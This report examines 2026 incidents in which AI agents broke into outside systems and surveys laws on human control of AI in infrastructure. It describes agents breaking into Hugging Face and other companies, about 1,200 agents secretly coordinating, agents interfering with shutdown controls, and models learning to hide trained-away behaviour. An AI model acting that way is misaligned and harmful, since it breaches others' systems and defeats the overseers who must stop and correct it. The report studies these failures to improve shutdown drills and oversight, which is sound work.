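If a company responds to an incident during training by simply training the model to stop the unwanted behaviour, the model may learn to do the same thing less visibly. The agencies therefore want recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

After an incident, the operator should notify everyone whose systems were affected, including anyone whose systems the agent only passed through. It should meet any legal duty to report, then voluntarily share details with NIST and the NSA. Where appropriate, it should inform the public as early as feasible.

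"As early as feasible" sets no fixed deadline. According to the Mitiga co-founder, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. Such an organisation would have six days to save the oldest evidence if it were told after 84 days, and would already have lost it if it were told after four months. A bill in the US Senate would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

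### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the initial training of its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said no particular incident prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company paused the general release of new advanced models.

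In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". He wants Congress to require several limits, including tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders and risk assessments before internal training. Evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Authorities could block the training or use of a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its capabilities.

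He also proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. The shorter wait is consistent with his argument about voluntary commitments, since a company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up.

### What the polls measured

Many Americans were uneasy about AI before the break-ins. Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025, and Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) covers a Gallup survey released that October. Polls after the disclosures appear in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

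| Poll | Date | Sample | Statement or concern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | August 2025 | Over 4,400 adults | AI will have consequences beyond our control | 67% |
| Gallup/SCSP | Published October 2025 | US adults | Foreign governments are at least somewhat likely to attack the US with AI within 20 years | Nearly 90% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most |
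| AP-NORC | Published October 2026 | US adults | It is extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control | About 80% |
| AP-NORC | Published October 2026 | US adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | October 2026 | Ipsos's KnowledgePanel | There is a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |

None of the later questions repeats an earlier one, so the table can't show how much the break-ins changed opinion. The way Ipsos asked its questions may account for the entire apparent ten-point rise between August 2025, when 47 per cent said AI was bad for humanity, and October 2026, when 57 per cent said it was bad for society. At least a fifth of the people in the first poll took neither side, while almost everyone in the second took one. Among those who took a side, at least 58 per cent were negative in 2025 and about 58 per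 cent in 2026.

The later polls show more clearly what people feared. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, but only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. More people in the CBS poll worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI acting on its own. Most preferred to slow AI development down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. The public therefore wanted something fairly close to what the companies were doing, but with government restrictions as well.

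### What caused each restriction

Internal findings explain most of the companies' pauses better than public pressure does. OpenAI restricted its research after the July break-in, paused training again after the September incident, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own researchers' concerns. It resumed training once it repaired its defences, a week before a poll found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. A company responding mainly to public opinion would probably have waited longer.

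Public attention had a clearer effect on disclosure. Google revealed Gemini's break-ins only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Without such pressure, a company could have fixed the problem without telling anyone, and outsiders might know of fewer incidents.

The companies' legal risk also grew, though they did not cite it as a reason for their pauses. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI and joined more than 20 other state attorneys general in urging Congress to regulate large AI models. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the October practices to become the standard for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If courts agree, ignoring the practices could become expensive for companies, even though the practices are voluntary.

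The agencies would probably have published something like the October practices even without the summer's break-ins. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST presented the practices as progress on a recommendation in the White House's AI plan of July 2025. NIST had also held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. But the break-ins gave the agencies a much better idea of what to prepare for.

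The accord looks more political. It let the companies show that they were acting and let Trump answer calls for action without supporting binding rules. Such an agreement can still lead to better audits, but given the signatories' incentives, outsiders have reason to look for evidence that it has.

Anthropic's commercial motives are the hardest to judge. It had listed its shares 11 days before announcing the delay, and they rose 15.9 per cent that day, though one day's rise doesn't show that Amodei expected to profit from the delay. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* notes critics' concern that tighter regulation would restrict competition and give established AI companies more influence over standards. But Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay gives up a substantial part of any lead.

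### What infrastructure operators took from the events

Simonovich argues that operators of critical infrastructure should treat the break-ins as near-misses. No power station was involved, but the agents got into fairly sophisticated live systems while pursuing some other goal. He worries most about the difference in speed between the agents and infrastructure companies, which can take months to discover an attack and recover from it.

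He recommends installing security updates faster, separating networks and keeping backups of known-safe settings that a plant can restore. But someone has to check that each update works with the plant's equipment, and a rushed update could itself interrupt the service. Separate networks and good backups help even when an operator can't update old equipment.

His advice is mostly about other people's agents, which an operator cannot switch off. On 1 December a panel that included representatives of OpenAI and the telecommunications company Comcast discussed the same danger. *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (Keith, 2026) reports calls there for closer cooperation between AI developers and infrastructure providers. Each utility could start by giving developers a contact who can act on a warning at any hour.

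Operators have more control over the agents they use themselves. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill" for any organisation considering agents, especially in national security or critical infrastructure. The organisation orders the agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach its systems and have stopped all activity. Agents should get no access to live systems until they pass.

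At a waterworks, the operator could order several agents to stop while they were adjusting pumps on a test installation. Staff would then check the pump controllers' logs for further commands, rather than rely only on the agents' reports that they had stopped, and look for jobs that the agents had scheduled for later or passed to one another. They would also check the state of the plant, because an agent that stops halfway through filling a tank may leave the pump running.

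The drill should include as many agents as the operator plans to use. METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately, had communicated with one another, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose each agent obeys a stop order 999 times in 1,000, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stop is

0.999¹² = 98.8 per cent for a team of 12, and
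0.999¹²⁰⁰ = 30 per cent for a group of 1,200.

Agents that communicate are not independent, so the real figure could be better or worse. The operator can largely avoid this problem by sending all the agents' commands through one gateway and closing it. The drill then tests an external limit instead of whether each agent obeys.

NIST's plans include tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined failure. These can reveal that nobody knows who may order a shutdown, but they can't test whether the shutdown works. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a warning from NIST's May workshop that isolating one computer may not contain an agent with access to several services. Only a drill on real equipment would show whether an operator had left the agent connected to one of those services.

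### Do test systems tell us about ordinary ones?

OpenAI says that the agents in the July break-in were research systems with reduced safeguards. Developers remove some safeguards to find out what a model can do, so its behaviour then may be a poor guide to the product a utility would buy. The models that Anthropic, Meta and Google tested were also in cybersecurity tests, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses, whereas an agent ordering spare parts would not.

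The incidents were also rare among the tests that Anthropic reviewed, affecting three organisations in 141,000 runs, or one for every 47,000 runs. At that rate, a utility whose agents did 1,000 jobs a day would have such an incident about every 47 days, but there is no good reason to expect the same rate. It should be lower for ordinary jobs because they don't involve hacking. But if some of the test runs had no route to the outside world, the rate among agents that do have one would be higher.

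The reply is that only the agents were in an unusual condition. Hugging Face was running its normal service, and its usual defences did not keep them out. An operator worried about intruders has little reason to care whether the agent that breaks in was a product or an experiment. Homeland Security News Wire adds that testing agents one at a time can miss what a group can do, which is true with or without the usual safeguards.

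Agents have also caused harm in ordinary use, as one did to Replit's customer. ITWeb cites the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database, which has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including deleted files, unauthorised payments and interference with shutdown controls. Thirty is a small number for four years, but nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how many jobs agents did without trouble.

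The six cybersecurity agencies had given advice on this uncertainty in May, before the break-ins. TinyFish quotes their advice to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" until evaluation methods improve, and to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

We can't learn from the July tests how often an ordinary agent would do such a thing, so the objection is correct on that point. But it is a much weaker reason to ignore what the agents proved able to do. A waterworks choosing an agent should therefore test the version it will use, with the usual safeguards on, but design the protection around its pumps to withstand an agent without them.

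## Laws that require human control of AI in infrastructure

The White House accord and NIST's October practices are voluntary, but the European Union, Montana and California have each proposed or passed binding rules for AI in infrastructure. Only Montana's rules apply so far, and they require a written policy. From December 2027, the EU will require that people be able to override and stop the system. A California bill would have required a person to approve the AI's actions before they took effect, but it failed in committee.

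### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI intended as a "safety component" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Recital 55*, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure itself or people's health, safety and property.

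Classification therefore depends on what the AI is for. Controlling a pump doesn't automatically make a system high-risk, and a sensor can be high-risk even if it controls nothing. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives worked examples, including an AI system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges. The Commission compares it to an emergency button, because the bridge can operate without it but people may die if it fails. The table lists some of the other examples.

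| Setting | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting the load on a network |
| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Analysing traffic flow without changing any signals |
| Water | Sensing water pressure; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicting when a pipeline needs maintenance |
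| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that only detect problems |
| Electricity | Finding anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; warning operators of a likely outage |

The examples accompany the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines are not law, but regulators will use them as a starting point.

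Some of the distinctions are hard to apply. Software that finds anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but not if operators check the anomalies only to "enrich the decision-making process". A supplier could probably describe the same product either way. The Commission accepts that a malfunction in a tool that forecasts grid imbalances could affect the grid's stability, but it does not class the tool as high-risk because it sees no direct link between the tool and the harm.

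According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a system can still be high-risk under the draft guidelines even if a human is involved. This rule is sensible because a person can act on a false reading. But it fits poorly with the examples in which an operator's presence seems to weigh against classifying the system as high-risk.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the classification as a "narrow gateway". A narrow class spares utilities a lot of paperwork for forecasting tools that can't control equipment, but a tool can become more important after a utility buys it. The Commission treats maintenance prediction as optional because other safeguards remain. Once a maintenance crew comes to rely on the tool, it is no longer optional, even though its intended purpose hasn't changed.

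For a high-risk system, Article 9 requires the provider, usually the developer, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life. Article 15 requires a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

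Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. For infrastructure it mostly guarantees a veto.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* reports that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027, giving companies another 16 months. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

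### Montana's Right to Compute Act

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mainly limits government restrictions on computing. State and local governments may restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) explains that this standard is strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that US courts apply to a law.

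One section covers AI that fully or partly controls critical infrastructure. The Montana Legislature weakened it considerably between the first draft and the final text.

| | First draft | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The operator must be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time" | No requirement |
| Fallback | The operator must have one, and review and test its plans every year | No requirement |
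| Risk policy | Must show how the facility would keep running without the AI | Must be "reasonable" and consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's |
| AI covered | Any machine-learning system that controls a facility | Only AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" |

The act requires the operator to develop the policy "after deploying the system", so the AI can be running the pumps before anyone has written down the risks. It sets no deadline or penalty and doesn't assign an agency to read the policy. A plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the requirement.

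The act never defines "consequential decision". In bills about algorithmic discrimination, the phrase usually means a decision about a person, such as whether to offer a job or a loan. If a court used that meaning, the act might not cover a pump controller. The act also exempts software that gives information or recommendations in ordinary language, as long as its terms of use forbid unlawful content. A chatbot that recommends valve settings to an operator would probably be exempt, although CISA and its partners single out large language models as unsuitable for safety decisions.

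MultiState reported that the bill's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, said most states were "going in the wrong direction because of fear-mongering" and that the result was unfair to business. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute supports the same idea, which he describes as a "freedom to innovate". The institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* adds that the American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for states, has produced one essentially identical to Montana's.

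These are reasons to avoid broad restrictions on computing, but they hardly explain why a power station shouldn't need a way to switch off its AI. The first draft let operators consider the disruption a shutdown might cause, and most careful operators would want a fallback anyway. Montana Free Press' *Senate Bill 212* (2025) still describes the law as "requiring shutdowns", so a reader who relied on the caption would think Montana has a protection it removed.

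### California's SB 833

A bill by California state senator Jerry McNerney began in February 2025 as a statement of intent to stop AI from making or carrying out plans for critical infrastructure without human oversight. By July, according to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), the bill required state agencies to have a person monitor AI used in critical infrastructure in real time, and review and approve "any plan or action" before the AI carried it out. Each agency would have had to train at least one employee for this work and assess its systems every year.

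The bill had a large exception. If the agency's oversight staff decided that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the AI's operation, the agency could review its actions periodically instead. Some exception was necessary, because a controller that acts every few seconds can't wait for a person to approve each action. But the agency using the AI would have decided when the exception applied, and a periodic review can find a mistake only after it has happened. Someone would still have been watching in real time, but the bill didn't explicitly give that person the power to stop the system.

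The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) sets out the arguments for and against the bill. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, supported it because "trial and error is not an option with critical infrastructure". Industry groups led by TechNet objected mainly to a separate requirement to report AI incidents, with a four-hour deadline for the most urgent. They argued that reports could expose trade secrets to hackers and that tight deadlines would distract staff from fixing the problem. McNerney removed the requirement, and the committee thought this had dealt with the main objection.

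The bill passed the Senate 37–0 and the committee 15–0. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025) then estimated that compliance might cost state agencies a total of tens of millions of dollars a year. The Office of Emergency Services alone expected to spend about $4.6 million in the first year, including the cost of six new full-time positions.

The total was uncertain partly because the state didn't know how much AI its agencies used. In an earlier survey, none of the 198 state bodies that replied reported any "high-risk" automated decision systems. The privacy committee found that hard to reconcile with the growing use of AI in infrastructure. One explanation is that the survey defined high-risk systems by their effect on matters such as housing, credit and health care, so an agency could have honestly left out a system that ran equipment.

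The Appropriations Committee set the bill aside in August 2025 and again on 13 August 2026, near the end of the two-year session. By then, the agencies' compliance deadline had passed. Cost is the most likely reason, though the bill's published history doesn't give one.

DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* that McNerney had already tried again with SB 1011, a bill for electricity and gas utilities. The first version would have required a person to approve every output of a high-risk automated system, and required utilities to test systems for 18 months before relying on them. Labour unions sponsored the bill, which was also meant to protect utility workers' jobs.

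The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' analysis, *SB 1011* (2026), found that the bill defined automated systems so broadly that it covered equipment utilities already relied on for safety. An automatic recloser cuts the power when it detects a fault on a line, then restores it if the fault was temporary. An automatic shut-off valve can stop the flow of gas after an earthquake. If either had to wait for human approval, the rule could cause the fires and injuries it was meant to prevent. The California Municipal Utilities Association called the bill a "de-facto ban" on automated decision systems for public utilities.

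McNerney narrowed the bill in May. The new version would instead have had the state's utilities regulator write standards by 2028, including human approval for AI that was high-risk, safety-sensitive or important to operations, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce still thought the definition of AI would catch decades-old control systems, and other opponents doubted that the regulator had the expertise. LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) shows that McNerney had the bill moved to the inactive file on 28 May.

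### One water network under three laws

Suppose a city owns its waterworks and uses an AI system to control the pressure in its pipes. Every five minutes the system sets the pump speeds at six stations and the positions of 20 motorised valves. Too much pressure can burst pipes. Lower pressure saves electricity and reduces leaks, but if it falls too far, dirty groundwater can enter through cracks and firefighters may find the hydrants dry.

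In the EU, whether the AI counted as high-risk would depend largely on how the city protected the network. If the AI only saved energy, while separate relief valves and fixed controls kept the pressure safe, it would resemble the optimisation tools that the Commission excludes. If the city also relied on the AI to detect and correct dangerous pressure, the AI would be much closer to the pressure sensor, which is high-risk.

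This gives the city a good incentive to keep its protective layers separate from the AI. But it also means an AI system with authority over every pump might not be required to have a stop procedure. If the system were high-risk, stopping it in a safe state would have to mean returning to conventional controls or to pump speeds known to be safe, because the taps would run dry if the pumps were turned off.

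Whether Montana's act covers an AI system could depend on which equipment the system controls. The act uses the list of facilities in Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025), which includes water treatment plants and pump stations but not water mains. The list comes from a trespassing law, so it names places that people might break into. An AI system that ran the pump stations would be covered if its decisions were "consequential", but one that only moved valves under the streets might not be. Even if the system were covered, the city would at most have to write a reasonable policy after switching it on.

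SB 833 applied to state agencies, so it would probably not have covered a city's waterworks, and SB 1011 did not cover water. If a state agency had run the same network under SB 833, a person would have had to approve 288 sets of changes a day, one every five minutes. At two minutes each, reading them would have taken more than nine and a half hours a day. The agency would very likely have called this disruptive and chosen periodic review.

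| | EU AI Act | Montana's act | SB 833, had it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover the city's AI? | If the AI has a direct safety function | If it runs a pump station and its decisions are "consequential" | Probably not, but it would cover a state agency |
| Must a person approve each change? | No | No | Yes, unless this is substantially disruptive |
| Must a person be able to stop the AI? | Yes, in a safe state | No | Not explicitly |
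| Must anyone plan for failures before launch? | Yes | No | Not explicitly |
| When does it apply? | From 2 December 2027 | Since April 2025 | Never |

None of the three would clearly require the city to keep an off switch for an AI system that only saved energy. Montana's first draft would have required one for the pump stations.

### Can a person supervise the system?

The EU's rules and the California bills depend on a person noticing a mistake and correcting it in time. In support of SB 833, the privacy committee noted that having a human in the loop is "a consistent feature of AI risk management frameworks", but the popularity of the idea does not show that it works.

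The first difficulty for a supervisor at the waterworks is time. If a valve slams shut, the moving water behind it stops suddenly and sends a wave of pressure back along the pipe. The rise in pressure is roughly

density of water × speed of the wave × change in the water's speed.

With water flowing at 1 metre per second and a wave speed of 1,000 metres per second, which is typical of a metal pipe, this is

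1,000 × 1,000 × 1 = 1,000,000 pascals, or 10 bar.

Closing a valve too fast in a city water main sends a pressure wave along the pipe. The wave travels a kilometre in a second, so the pipe could burst before an operator had read the alarm. Requiring an operator's approval first would help only if the operator realised that the valve would close too fast. A motor that physically can't close the valve in less than several minutes is a much better safeguard, and it works without anyone watching.

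When a failure develops slowly, the operator has time to respond but may not have the information to notice it. If a faulty gauge reads too high and the AI lowers the pressure to compensate, the operator's screen shows the same false reading, as with the faulty thermometer in the cooling examples. Article 14 would make the operator aware of automation bias, but that awareness would not give them a second reading to check against the first.

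The loss of practice, already a worry for grid operators, increases as the AI improves. If the AI runs the network 99.5 per cent of the time, people run it for about 44 hours a year, or about nine hours for each of five shifts. If the AI runs it 99.95 per cent of the time, each shift gets less than an hour a year.

Operators can also make things worse by intervening. Suppose 10 of the AI's next 10,000 proposals are dangerous, and an operator rejects 80 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the safe ones. The operator will stop 8 dangerous changes and about 100 safe ones. This trade-off is worthwhile if a rejection merely leaves the pumps as they were. If every rejection costs money or means waking an engineer, managers will probably press the operator to reject fewer proposals.

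Designers may also leave out other protections because they expect a person to step in, as Boeing did when it let MCAS rely on one sensor. A law that requires human oversight and little else could have a similar effect, and might get the operator blamed for failures that nobody could have caught. Waymo's overloaded assistants and the people who click "allow" without reading show that adding a person is not enough.

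### When supervision can work

The best reply is that these jobs were badly designed. People can supervise a machine when they have enough time, independent information, regular practice and real power to stop it. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had never heard of MCAS either, but they had time to work out a response and switches that could stop it. They might not have survived if they had responded more slowly or lacked the switches, so their survival is evidence that the conditions mattered as well as the pilots.

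The city could give its water operators the time, information, practice and authority to take over from the AI. Storage tanks give them time, because the network can run for a while on stored water. Operators can check the AI's readings against gauges it doesn't use. Each shift could run the network by hand for a few hours a month, though this would use some extra electricity. The operator on duty should also be able to return to conventional controls without asking a manager or having to justify every false alarm afterwards.

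The AI Act goes some way towards this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The narrowed SB 1011 was also promising, because the Senate's analysis suggested that the regulator might need to decide case by case how much human review each use required. That would be slower than applying a single rule, but the regulator could require an engineer's approval for a new pressure limit while allowing a shut-off valve to operate without approval.

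The utility could also measure whether supervision works by occasionally putting a dangerous proposal on the operator's screen, with the connection to the pumps blocked, and recording whether the operator rejects it. If operators rejected 30 out of 30 such proposals, the utility could use the 3/*n* rule to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that they miss fewer than about one in ten. A miss rate of one in ten would be far too high if supervision were the only protection, but supervision would still be useful alongside relief valves and slow-closing motors. The tests would have to resemble the faults that the utility worries about and take place during ordinary shifts, because people pay more attention when they know they are being tested.

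Real incidents would provide better evidence than drills. The reporting requirement that McNerney removed from SB 833 would have produced some of that evidence, since each report would have had to describe how well human oversight worked in detecting or preventing the incident.
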